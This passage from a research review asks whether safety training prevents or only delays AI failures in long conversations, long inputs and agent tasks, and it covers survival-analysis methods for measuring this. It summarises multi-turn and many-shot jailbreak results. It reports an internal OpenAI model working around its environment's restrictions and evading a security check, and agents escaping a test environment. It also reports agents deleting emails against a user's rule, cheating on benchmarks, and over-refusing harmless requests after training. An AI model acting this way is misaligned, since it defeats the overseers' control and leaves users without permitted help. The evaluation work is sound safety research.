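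Ding and colleagues measured a way of speaking, such as admitting to liking Python, rather than harmful behaviour. The size of the drift also depends on the judge. In the 57 sessions, the main judge found an average drift of 0.165 for Claude Sonnet 5, but five judges disagreed even on whether the average was above zero. They agreed more closely on which models drift more. The test on 23 models is also limited because every model read a session written by Claude, so for most of them the "earlier replies" were not their own.

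In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) connect drift more directly to harm. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a pirate, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded the average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is a model's average activation when it behaves normally minus its average across the roles. They tracked drift in a conversation by measuring how far the activations in each reply pointed along this axis.

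The models stayed near their normal position during programming and practical questions, but moved away from it when users made emotional disclosures or asked about the model's own nature. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted over several turns and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts, much as in OpenAI's example. The researchers prevented this with activation capping, which steers the model only when its activations leave their normal range along the axis.

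In this experiment, programming conversations drifted less than emotional ones, so drift depends on the content of the conversation and not on length alone. The experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from the user's words and how much from the model's replies.

The two teams seem to disagree about conversations about programming, which kept models stable in one study and changed their manner in the other, but they probably measured different things. Ding and colleagues steered along one such axis and could not reproduce the changes in their scores. A model may start expressing preferences without moving towards the behaviour that worried Lu and colleagues.

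### Ten turns with and without extra training

None of these drift experiments compares a model before and after safety training. *SaFeR-Steer* does, for two versions of the image-and-text model Qwen2.5-VL, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The training has three stages:

1. A program expands single harmful or harmless questions into conversations of up to ten turns.
2. One model plays the user and rewrites each message to fit the conversation so far, while another writes safe answers. Qwen learns to imitate those answers.
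3. In reinforcement learning, a tutor model scores each of Qwen's replies and adapts the next attack to it. The reward for a conversation is λ × (lowest reply score) + (1 − λ) × (average reply score), with λ between 0 and 1, so one bad reply cannot disappear in a good average.

GPT-5-nano then rated the safety of every reply in 3,227 test conversations from −3 to 3. The main analysis counts the first reply that scores below 2 as the failure. This rule is strict, because a bare refusal scores 0 and so counts as a failure, while a refusal with a lecture scores 2 and does not. With a threshold of 0, only replies that GPT-5-nano rated harmful count. The table shows the estimated share of conversations with no failure by turn 10 for each threshold.

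| A score counts as a failure if it is below | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

The benefit over ten turns is large under every definition, and bare refusals do not explain it. But the same figures are consistent with very different outcomes after turn 10. If the trained model has a constant hazard of 3.4% per turn, about 71% of conversations reach turn 10 without a failure, and only 18% reach turn 50. If instead the model would never fail in the conversations that survive ten turns, the share at turn 50 is still 71%. The curves for these two cases can be almost the same up to turn 10. By turn 100, the constant hazard would have produced failures in 97% of conversations, nearly as many as in the original model, so training would have deferred failures rather than prevented them.

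The paper's other results are mixed. After training, 32.2% of the 3B model's conversations contained an unsafe reply, down from 82.1%, but only 2.6% failed at the last turn, down from 55.7%. If training had mainly delayed failures, more of them should have occurred at the last turn.

The results on SafeMT, a benchmark from another group, are less reassuring. They show how often attacks on the 3B model succeeded in conversations of different lengths.

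| Length of conversation | 2 turns | 4 turns | 6 turns | 8 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 25.6% | 41.9% | 38.4% | 33.5% |
| After training | 6.2% | 16.7% | 17.7% | 20.8% |

Training prevented about 76% of attacks that would otherwise have succeeded at two turns, but only 38% at eight. An early decline like this is what we would expect if training only delayed unwanted behaviour. However, the figures for each length come from different conversations, so they are not cumulative failure rates. According to the paper, the longer conversations in its tests also came with stronger attacks, so the decline can't be attributed to length.

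The comparison with older methods supports the idea that safety learned in short exchanges carries over only partly to longer ones. TIS, a method that trains on single exchanges, raised the 3B model's pass rate by 24.9 points on single-turn tests and 14.4 points on multi-turn tests. These gains are only roughly comparable because the two kinds of test have different pass marks. In a more direct comparison, supervised training on single-turn data led to a multi-turn pass rate of 21.8%, while training on multi-turn data led to 41.6%.

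### Deciding again before each reply

If an early decision to refuse stops influencing later replies, a model could make a new decision at every turn. *ShallowDefend* tests this with models that write an assessment and a decision label, such as COMPLY or REFUSE, before each reply. The label comes after the whole conversation so far, close to the reply it is meant to control.

Reinforcement learning rewards the last turn of each training conversation, where the attacker asks for the harmful content. In one version, a simple rule checks whether the label is right, since the experimenters know which conversations are harmful. In the other, a judge model scores the reply. The table gives results for the label-checking version. The safe share is an average over five sets of multi-turn attacks, one of which was written by people.

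| | Llama-3.1-8B: before | after | Qwen3-8B: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies, average | 59.9% | 90.4% | 46.1% | 93.4% |
| Safe replies, human-written attacks | 38.0% | 58.5% | 22.3% | 75.2% |
| Harmless XSTest questions refused | 10.0% | 20.4% | 7.2% | 26.4% |

Training with the judge model's reward gave an average share of safe responses of 92.9% for Llama and 87.6% for Qwen. Instructing the models to assess and decide, without training them, raised this share only to between 60.5% and 71.8%, so most of the gain came from training. Training a model to assess the request without writing a decision removed most of the protection. Keeping the decision but removing the assessment reduced safety much less, but led to more refusals of harmless requests.

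The attacks follow fixed scripts, so the trained and untrained models receive the same user messages, and any difference in their results can't come from one facing a milder user. However, the attacker never reacts to a refusal, and the paper leaves adaptive attackers as an open problem. The evaluation also scores only the final reply, so it doesn't measure when a model first fails (onset) or how likely it is to fail at each turn if it hasn't already (hazard). A model that gave a harmful reply at turn 3 could still pass.

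### Results under deliberate pressure

Cisco's security researchers tested 15 commercial models with both single prompts and multi-turn attacks. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) reports success rates from 2.19% to 64.91% for single prompts and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The change in success rate between the two kinds of attack differed from model to model.

| Successful attacks | Single prompt | Multi-turn |
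|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Multi-turn attacks can succeed more often even if the safeguard does not erode, because the attacker can try more than once. If each attempt against GPT-5.4 had an independent 2.74% chance of success, about ten attempts would be enough to reach the multi-turn rate of 24.68%. Real attempts are not independent, and the attackers adapted theirs, but the calculation shows how much repetition alone could contribute. Conley and Chang do not compare early turns with late ones.

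All three Amazon models tested resisted multi-turn attacks better than single-prompt attacks. This is evidence against a general rule that conversation weakens safeguards, but the two tests used different attacks, and the single prompts may have better targeted these models' weaknesses. The tests also left out the filters that a finished product may add.

Constantin (July 2026) reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The 88% in the article's headline matches the May figure for Grok 4.1 Fast. That figure covers many kinds of harmful request, so it is not a success rate for questions about biological weapons.

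Some newer models have resisted attacks much better. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to make a model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack the testers ran, and no universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests, was found for less than an estimated $14,000. These estimates don't measure how safe a model stays over many turns, so a model could resist expensive attacks and still become less safe over weeks of friendly conversation with someone like Brooks, who was not attacking the model.

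## What long inputs and long agent tasks do to refusals

In a long conversation, the number of turns and the number of tokens grow together, so either could cause a loss of safety. But tokens can also grow without more turns, as when a user pastes a whole book into one message, or an agent works for hours on a single request while files and tool outputs fill its input.

Input length also differs from time. A model that receives 100,000 tokens at once doesn't respond at 50,000, so it can't fail there. The failure rate at each length is therefore a separate measurement, and it can decrease as well as increase with length. To test whether a safety intervention only delays failures, experimenters have to compare models with and without it at each length and see whether its benefit at short lengths disappears at long ones.

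### Prompts full of examples

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that models became more likely to answer a harmful request as the prompt included more examples of an assistant complying. Fine-tuning a model to refuse such prompts "merely delayed the jailbreak", and harmful answers still appeared once the prompt included enough examples.

The effect followed a power law, which makes the difference between delay and prevention easy to see. Let L(n) be the negative log-probability of the harmful answer after n examples, so that a lower L means a likelier answer. Then

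L(n) = C × n^(−α),

and L falls to a given danger level L* after

n* = (C / L*)^(1/α)

examples. Training that only raises C delays the failure. If α = 0.5, for instance, doubling C quadruples n*. Training that reduces α to zero prevents the failure, because further examples then have no effect.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that fine-tuning can also reduce α. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed ordinary conversations with attacks that ended in a proper reply. After this training, adding examples to the prompt no longer made the unwanted answer more likely on three of four test sets. On the fourth it still did, and they projected that the model would fail at about 32,000 tokens, four times the window they used. That projection extends well beyond the 48 prompt examples they tested. A delay that long would amount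 to prevention for a model limited to their window, but not for one that accepts a million tokens.

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of prompt length and number of examples separately. In Llama and Qwen models with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, length affected attack success more than the number or harmfulness of the examples did. With hostile instructions, attack success rose, fell and then rose again near the maximum length, so a test at one length could miss a weakness at another. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the inputs were very long.

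### Agent tasks padded to 200,000 tokens

Researchers have also tested how input length affects agents, using AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, text related to the task's subject, or other tasks that the model was told to ignore.

As inputs grew longer, refusal rates for harmful tasks changed differently across models. GPT-4.1-nano's rose from about 5% to about 40%. GPT-5's stayed high, though the researchers could test it only up to 150,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1's stayed between 10% and 20% for most kinds of harm. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but to about half in the detailed results, so the size of the drop is less certain than its direction.

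The harmless tasks show why refusal rates alone are hard to interpret. Models with windows of one or two million tokens lost more than half their performance at 100,000 tokens, on harmless and harmful tasks alike. Grok 4 Fast's performance on harmless tasks collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. A model that can no longer carry out tasks may do less harm even if it refuses less often. If r is the share of harmful tasks it refuses and c is the share of the rest that it can complete, the share it completes is

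(1 − r) × c.

In an invented example, longer inputs cut the refusal rate r from 80% to 10%, and cut c, the share of unrefused tasks that the model completes, from 90% to 10%. Completed harmful tasks then fall from 18% to 9% of requests, although someone looking only at the refusal rate would conclude that safety had collapsed. This protection comes from the model's poor performance on long inputs, so it would disappear in a newer model that handles them well.

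A rise in refusals can mislead in the same way. GPT-4.1-nano may have become more cautious, or it may have declined tasks it could no longer follow. If it also refuses more harmless tasks at the same length, greater caution about harm does not explain the rise well. DeepSeek-V3.1 kept its abilities best, and its steady refusal rate suggests that longer inputs don't necessarily weaken refusals. However, it refused few harmful tasks to begin with, so its refusal rate could not have fallen much.

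The study has other limits. The researchers used the easiest version of the tasks, with hints, and could not separate the models' behaviour from the effects of filters added by hosting companies. They also had no versions of the models without safety training for comparison, so even Grok 4 Fast's drop in refusals does not show that safety training only delayed unwanted behaviour.

The researchers also distinguished refusing at once from refusing after at least one tool call. For example, an agent might search for material for a harmful post and refuse only when it has to publish it. They suggest that this happens because many tools and intermediate steps also have legitimate uses. Longer inputs increased the proportion of late refusals, especially for Grok 4 Fast. This is the reverse of deferral, since the agent acts before the safeguard takes effect. Evaluators who count the whole run as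 a refusal will miss any harm done in the early steps, so they should date onset from the first harmful action, whether or not the agent later stops.

### Tools can weaken refusals without a long input

Giving a model tools can make it refuse less often, even when the input contains no padding. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent.

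An agent's prompt is also longer than a chatbot's, so the team compared it with a chatbot prompt of about the same length. They measured how well a refusal signal in the model's activations separated harmful requests from harmless ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

| Prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B | Separation |
|---|---|
| Chatbot | 0.927 |
| Chatbot, lengthened to match the agent prompt | 0.916 |
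| Agent | 0.740 |
| Agent, with tools described in plain text | 0.885 |

Length hardly affected the signal. Most of the loss came from the structured format in which software describes tools to a model, and rewriting the same descriptions as plain text recovered most of what was lost. Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to associate this format with taking action.

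These scores measure an internal signal, not refusals, but a safeguard based on the finding also raised refusals of harmful requests from 23.8% to 70.6% across four models. The safeguard judges each request with the tools described in plain text, then lets the agent use the original format for requests it considers safe. The failure occurs as soon as the agent receives the request, so it can appear without a long task.

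### Harmful aims that a model has to infer

A long input can also hide what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* found that models are less safe when they have to piece together a harmful aim from fragments. The table shows the share of safe responses at each length. The figures for inferred aims are averages over three ways of dividing up the aim.

| | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
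|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright, 15 models | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Inferred, 15 models | 55% | 43% | 42% |
| Inferred, GPT-oss-120b | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| Inferred, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| Inferred, GPT-5.2 | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Inferred, Qwen3-Next-80B | 44% | 64% | 60% |

Adding 64,000 tokens lowered the average rate of safe responses by 13 points when the model had to infer the request's aim, and almost all of that drop came within the first 16,000 tokens. The effect varied widely between models. GPT-oss-120b's rate fell by 51 points, while Qwen3-Next's rose. Gemini 3 Flash was unusual because its rate for explicit requests also fell sharply, from 100% to 55%.

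A judge model rates each response from 1 to 5. Only a 5, which means the response fulfils the harmful aim, counts as unsafe. Partial help and confused answers therefore count as safe, which could explain some of the apparent improvement at greater lengths.

Harmless aims, split into fragments in the same way, test whether a model can still put the fragments together. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of the harmless aims, but only 40% to 53% of its responses to the harmful ones were safe. It could evidently still combine the fragments, so a general decline in ability does not explain its unsafe responses.

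Responses were much safer with more reasoning. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe responses 12% of the time with low reasoning effort, 40% with medium and 63% with high. In its traces, GPT-oss-20b failed to recognise the aim as harmful in 72.7% of cases with low effort and 13.0% with high effort. Failure to recognise harm explains these results better than a safeguard that wears off with length, although the traces do not prove that better recognition caused the improvement.

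The experimenters also tested two kinds of safety fine-tuning, SafePATH and STAR-1, on a distilled 7B reasoning model. Both raised its rate of safe responses to explicit harmful requests from 72% to 100%. When the model had to infer the harmful aim, safe responses rose from 34.2% to 82.3% with SafePATH and to 55.0% with STAR-1. The training therefore prevented some harm in these cases, but less reliably than when the aim was explicit. It also made the model refuse many more harmless XSTest questions, raising refusals from 1.6% to 41.2% with SafePATH and to 36.4% with STAR-1.

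### Rules given long before the action

An agent may also break a rule because the user stated it much earlier. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to ask before deleting any email. After many unrelated exchanges, the user asks the agent to continue cleaning the inbox, and it deletes emails without asking.

The team built 103 such scenarios, varying the length of the history and whether the user repeated the rule when resuming the task. None of the scenarios included an attack on the agent. The table shows how often agents completed the task but broke the rule.

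| | Short history, rule repeated | Short, not repeated | Long, rule repeated | Long, not repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.5% | 4.1% | 2.5% | 31.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0% | 4.9% | 17.5% | 25.0% |

GPT-5.5 did not break the rule more often after a long history if the user repeated the rule. This is what we would expect if instructions lose influence as the conversation goes on. Llama-3.1-8B broke the rule more often after a long history even when the user had just repeated it. The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens but 56 to 160 turns, so the number of turns may matter more here than the number of tokens. The rules came from the user, so the results do not show that refusals learned in safety training lose influence in the same way.

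Shen and colleagues then ask what happens if an agent keeps getting opportunities to break a rule. If the chance of breaking it were a constant 12.4% per opportunity, 73% of agents would break it within ten opportunities. But 12.4% is an average over scenarios, and in some scenarios agents may never break the rule.

A hazard that falls towards zero can still make failure certain. Suppose the hazard at the k-th opportunity is 1/(k + 1). The chance of surviving n opportunities is then 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero as n grows. If the hazard is 1/(k + 1)² instead, the chance of surviving never drops below one half. Shen and colleagues prove that failure is certain if the lower bounds on the hazards add up to infinity. Preventing failure over an unlimited task therefore requires a hazard that falls fast enough, or a check that blocks every violation.

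The STAR-Guard safeguard restores relevant rules to the current prompt and checks each proposed action before the agent carries it out. It reduced GPT-5.5's violation rate after a long history from 12.4% to zero in 515 runs, though a test of that size could still miss a low violation rate. The agent also safely completed 94.0% of tasks, up from 76.3%.

Many systems replace an agent's history with a summary when its input nears the length limit. This step, called compaction, can also delete a rule altogether. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from cases where the rule stays in the text but has less influence as the text grows.

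Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, counted how many rules summaries omitted in programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted 1.93. GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries omitted 2.73 rules on average and Claude Opus 4.6's omitted 0.51, so part of the rise may reflect which models were still producing summaries late in a run. But later summaries also build on earlier ones, so a rule missing from one seldom returns.

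In 44 real programming sessions, summaries dropped 36.8% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone, but only 6.2% of requirements for the product. An agent can often recover product requirements from its files, whereas prohibitions may exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues found that cheating in these tasks began before the first summary, when the rules were still in the input. Losing the rules therefore cannot explain why the cheating started, though it might make later cheating more frequent.

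### Unwanted behaviour in long autonomous work

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's existing evaluations had missed, and OpenAI paused access. In one case, the user had told the model to post results only on an internal channel, but the task's instructions were to publish them. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its working environment, then published the results. In another case, it evaded a security check through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone.

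A test that stopped after half an hour would have missed the first of these failures. Safety training may have only delayed the behaviour, but the late onset is not enough to show this. Earlier models gave up when they met such restrictions, so the new model's persistence may have created the failure. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare equally persistent models with and without the safety training.

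There is also some evidence that instructions lose their effect over time. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training to address this kept the model aligned for longer. OpenAI gives no failure rates by hour, so we can't tell whether the training prevented failures or delayed them beyond the period it observed.

OpenAI changed the model and turned the incidents into new evaluations. It now argues that tests should match real tasks in length as well as content. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

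For GPT-6 Astra, released later in 2026, OpenAI monitored every sequence of actions in full, including the model's reasoning, and required an alignment evaluation before internal use. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company paused training again in September, after agents had escaped a secure test environment despite earlier security upgrades.

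## How to measure whether a failure was delayed or prevented

Most of the tests described so far record whether an answer failed, or what share of replies were unsafe at a given turn. To tell a delay from a reduction, an evaluator also needs to record when each answer or conversation first failed, and to follow the treated and untreated models for the same length of time. Identifying when a failure began takes some care, because answers often begin with a refusal, hedging or background before they turn harmful.

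### Where the harmful part of an answer begins

*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) describes a guard of the same name, a small classifier that checks another model's output. The paper defines the onset as the first character of the earliest passage that makes an answer unsafe. An answer that declines a request and then gives the procedure anyway is still unsafe, and its onset is where the procedure starts. If an answer starts with the procedure, its onset is zero.

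For most of the training data, a judge model quoted the first passage that made each answer unsafe, and software located that passage in the answer. The team did not train on answers that two judges disagreed about. For a later set, a model wrote the safe opening and the harmful continuation separately, so the team knew exactly where the harm began.

*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured how early harm appears by asking the language model Kimi-K2 to find the first harmful word in each harmful sample. That word was among the first ten in only 1.25% of samples. Kimi-K2 matched human judgements of whole answers 97% of the time, but the paper does not report how accurately the model located the first harmful word.

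This finding is compatible with shallow safety training. Whether a model refuses depends largely on the first words of its response, and those words can be harmless themselves. For example, opening with "Sure, here is an overview" makes a harmful continuation much more likely.

The first set of HaloGuard training data differs considerably from *Kelp*'s: 97.8% of its unsafe answers were harmful from the first token. This is probably partly because Lenin and colleagues got their harmful answers from models with reduced safety training, which tend to start answering at once, while the *Kelp* team used ordinary chat models. The definitions of harm also differ. HaloGuard's labels can count a compliant opening as unsafe because the guard reads it together with the request, whereas Kimi-K2 looked for a harmful word.

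In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used a language model to mark each sentence as harmful or harmless, and software then labelled every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as harmful. About a third of the words in harmful answers got this label, spread fairly evenly from beginning to end. About two in five of the harmful answers the team collected came from an uncensored model.

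An evaluator therefore can't compare onsets from different studies. Within one study, most reasonable definitions of onset will do if the evaluator applies the same one to the treated and untreated models. None of these figures is evidence of a delay, because none comes from comparing a model with and without a safety intervention.

In conversations, the evaluator should record the label of every reply as well as the turn of the first failure. In *TAF-MED*, the test with users seeking medical guidance, 495 of the 2,521 conversations that were unsafe at the second turn were safe again at the third. This recovery may matter a good deal after a rude or flattering reply, but it comes too late after dangerous instructions, because the user already has them. The judge also used a middle grade, "leaky". In 93 conversations, the replies went from safe to leaky to unsafe, so counting leaky replies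 as failures would move the first failure from the third turn to the second.

### How guards use onset labels

A streaming guard reads an answer while the model is writing it, so that software can stop the answer partway. One such guard, HaloGuard 2.0, estimates at each token the probability that the answer so far is unsafe. Its training data labels tokens before the onset of harm "safe" and all later ones "unsafe". When an answer turns harmful midway, training gives the tokens within 16 places of the onset three to five times as much weight as the others, because they determine when the guard reacts.

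In use, the software stops an answer when one token scores at least 0.975 or two in a row score at least 0.70. Users can see everything between the start of the harmful text and the stop, unless the software holds back the latest text. The number of tokens in that gap measures how much harmful text gets through.

A guard can also react too early. Lenin and colleagues tested the first version of their guard on 332 pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair responded to the same request, but only one turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged the harmful answer and passed the safe one in 13.9% of pairs. It flagged both in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. On the harmful answers, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harm began. They conclude that its decisions depended on the request and hardly at all on the answer. Nearly every unsafe answer in its training data was harmful from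 the start, so training did little to make it use later text.

To correct this, they trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 new answers. About half of these were unsafe, and 51.2% of the unsafe ones opened with safe text. The corrected copy scored worse on standard benchmarks, so they averaged its weights with the original guard's and released the result. In an earlier round of this work, the corrected copy detected 72.6% of the cases where an answer became unsafe partway through, compared with 47.6% for the averaged guard, but its benchmark score was 76.3 instead of 81.0. The guard with the best benchmark score may therefore not be the best at identifying when a failure begins.

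Li, Wu and colleagues trained the guard Kelp on labels for whole answers, without labels for where harm begins. They relied on a rule of thumb that harmful answers start out harmless. The training pushes the guard to rate the first ten tokens as safe and the last ten according to the label of the whole answer. It also penalises predictions that jump back and forth or return from harmful to safe. This works well for stopping harmful answers. When the software replaced flagged answers with a refusal, the share of harmful answers from Qwen3-8B fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. But such a guard is unsuitable for finding out whether harm starts late, because it was trained on the assumption that it does.

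Li, Wu and colleagues also compared Kelp with SafeDecoding, a method that changes how the model picks its next token. SafeDecoding lowered the share of harmful answers only to 14.4%. The researchers observed that it affected just the first one or two tokens and left the rest of the answer unprotected.

The stopping rule also affects when harm is recorded as starting. The guard made by Li, Sheng and colleagues stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens. A larger k causes fewer false alarms but more misses and later stops. If an evaluator treats the stop as the start of the harm, an intervention that makes harmful answers more hedged will seem to delay the harm, because the guard processes more text before it has flagged k tokens.

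### Conversations that end before they fail

Some conversations stop before anything goes wrong, and the evaluator can't tell when they would have failed. Statisticians call such cases censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses censored cases for as long as they last:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

Here nⱼ is the number of conversations that reach turn j without failing, and dⱼ is the number that fail at that turn. Each dⱼ/nⱼ estimates the hazard at turn j, so this is the survival formula with estimated hazards put in.

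Suppose an evaluator starts 100 conversations. At turn 1, 5 fail and another 15 end without a failure. Of the 80 left, 8 fail at turn 2. Then

S(2) = 95/100 × 72/80 = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855,

so an estimated 14.5% have failed by turn 2.

Dividing the 13 failures by 100 conversations gives 13%, which is too low because it treats the 15 missing conversations as if none would have failed at turn 2. Leaving those 15 out gives 13/85, or 15.3%, which is too high because it also leaves out the turn they completed safely. The Kaplan–Meier method applies the other conversations' 10% failure rate at turn 2 to the missing 15. That adds 1.5 expected failures to the 13 observed, giving 14.5 failures per 100 conversations, or 14.5%.

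*A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) introduces the method with an example of 100 breast cancer patients, of whom 5 die in the first year and 10 in the second. Nobody drops out, so the estimated risk of death within two years is 15%. The correction matters only when some cases end early.

It also works only if the cases that end early resemble those that continue. This is a fair assumption if a logging fault cut off conversations at random, but doubtful if users left because the replies were getting worse. Without any assumption about the 15 conversations that ended early, the failure rate in the example could be anything from 13%, if none of them would have failed, to 28%, if all of them would have.

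The estimate is also less precise than "14.5%" suggests. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate its uncertainty, gives a standard error of

0.855 × √(5/(100 × 95) + 8/(80 × 72)) ≈ 0.037,

so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 22%. It usually widens at later turns, where fewer conversations are left. Those are the turns that matter most for detecting a delay.

### When a refusal ends the conversation

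Now suppose that the 15 conversations ended because the model refused and the user gave up. We then know that they can't fail at turn 2 in this test. In medical statistics, an event that rules out the one under study is called a competing risk. For example, a fatal heart attack is a competing risk in a study of cancer deaths.

Satagopan and colleagues handle this in two steps. They first calculate the share of cases that have had neither event so far, counting both the failure and the competing event as endings. They then multiply this share by the hazard of the failure at the next step, and add up the results over all steps. In the example, 5% fail at turn 1 and 80% get through it with neither a failure nor a refusal. At turn 2, 8 of these 80 fail, a hazard of 10%. The cumulative failure rate is therefore

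0.05 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 13%.

The plain count was right. The Kaplan–Meier figure of 14.5% estimates something different. According to *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research*, which covers the same problem in kidney patients, researchers have interpreted such estimates as describing an ideal world without the competing events. Here, that would be a world in which no refusal ever ended a conversation.

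The difference can be much larger when refusals are common, as this invented example shows.

| | Ended by a refusal at turn 1 | Failed at turn 2 | Share that failed | Kaplan–Meier estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 50% | 50% |
| Treated | 60 of 100 | 20 of the remaining 40 | 20% | 50% |

The intervention prevents 30 failures, but an evaluator who treats refusals as missing data will find no benefit. The Kaplan–Meier calculation assumes that the 60 conversations with refusals would have failed as often as the other 40, which removes the effect safety training is meant to have.

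Within a single answer, the natural end of the text is also a competing outcome, because an answer that finishes safely after 300 tokens cannot turn harmful at token 400. If the software cuts an answer off at its 2,000-token limit, that answer is censored, because the model might have gone on to write something harmful. An evaluator therefore has to record why each answer ended. Refusals are usually short, so treating every ending as censoring would again hide much of the benefit of safety training.

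In a test with a fixed script, the evaluator can avoid the problem by sending the next message even after a refusal. The refusal then counts as a safe reply, and the model may still fail later. This measures how often the model fails when users keep asking, while letting refusals end the conversation measures how often it fails when users give up. Either can be the right test, but the two failure rates can differ a great deal, so evaluators should choose before they start and report which one they used. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions*, which discusses deaths in COVID-19 studies, notes that Kaplan–Meier and the two-step method agree exactly when there are no competing events.

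### Two studies that use survival analysis

Li, Krishnan and Padman recorded when nine language models stopped answering correctly under repeated follow-up messages. They used 700 questions and eight types of follow-up, from "Are you sure?" to a claim of expert knowledge. They counted conversations that were still correct after the eighth follow-up as censored, and fitted several statistical models to find what made an early failure more likely.

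Two of these models correspond to two ways in which a safety intervention could work. A Cox model assumes that a factor multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx),

where h₀ is the hazard without the factor, x measures the factor and β its effect. An accelerated failure time model assumes that the factor multiplies the time until failure, so an effect of 2 means that every failure takes twice as long to arrive. If the hazard is small and constant, the two descriptions are nearly equivalent, because halving the hazard doubles the average time to failure. If it is not constant, they can predict quite different curves.

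The accelerated failure time models predicted the failures better than the Cox models, with an average prediction error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34. One reason is that the effect of a sudden change of subject between two user messages on the hazard varied between turns. In a safety test, a single hazard ratio can therefore be misleading, because an intervention that strongly reduces the hazard at turn 1 and slightly raises it at turn 20 could have the same average effect as one that reduces it moderately throughout.

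The team also found that conversations whose subject had moved further in total seemed safer, which it interprets as adaptation by the models. But this total grows with every turn, so conversations that last longer tend to have higher totals. This may explain some of the apparent protection, at least in the statistical models that use a single total for each conversation. The paper describes the quarter of conversations with the largest totals as failing earliest, which is hard to reconcile with protection. Evaluators of safety interventions should avoid sorting conversations by anything that accumulates until a failure occurs.

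The fitted curves can also be used to warn of a failure during a conversation. If a conversation has not failed by turn t, the chance that it will fail within the next two turns is 1 − S(t + 2)/S(t). On 140 conversations held out for testing, an alarm based on this formula went off before 76% of the 88 failures, typically two turns ahead. It also went off in 19% of the 52 conversations that never failed. The team calculated these alarms afterwards, so the study does not show that anyone could have used them to prevent a failure.

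*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the study with the twenty-minute waiting task, covers 84,540 runs with eight models, whose hazards differed widely in shape. To measure the effect of the instructions, the researchers used the regression

log[h(t)/(1 − h(t))] = αₜ + βx,

where αₜ lets the hazard change freely from step to step and β is the effect of an instruction. Telling a model to play a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of giving in at each step by 8.65. In this version, β is the same at every step. A test for delay needs a separate β for early and late steps, so that it can detect a benefit that disappears or reverses.

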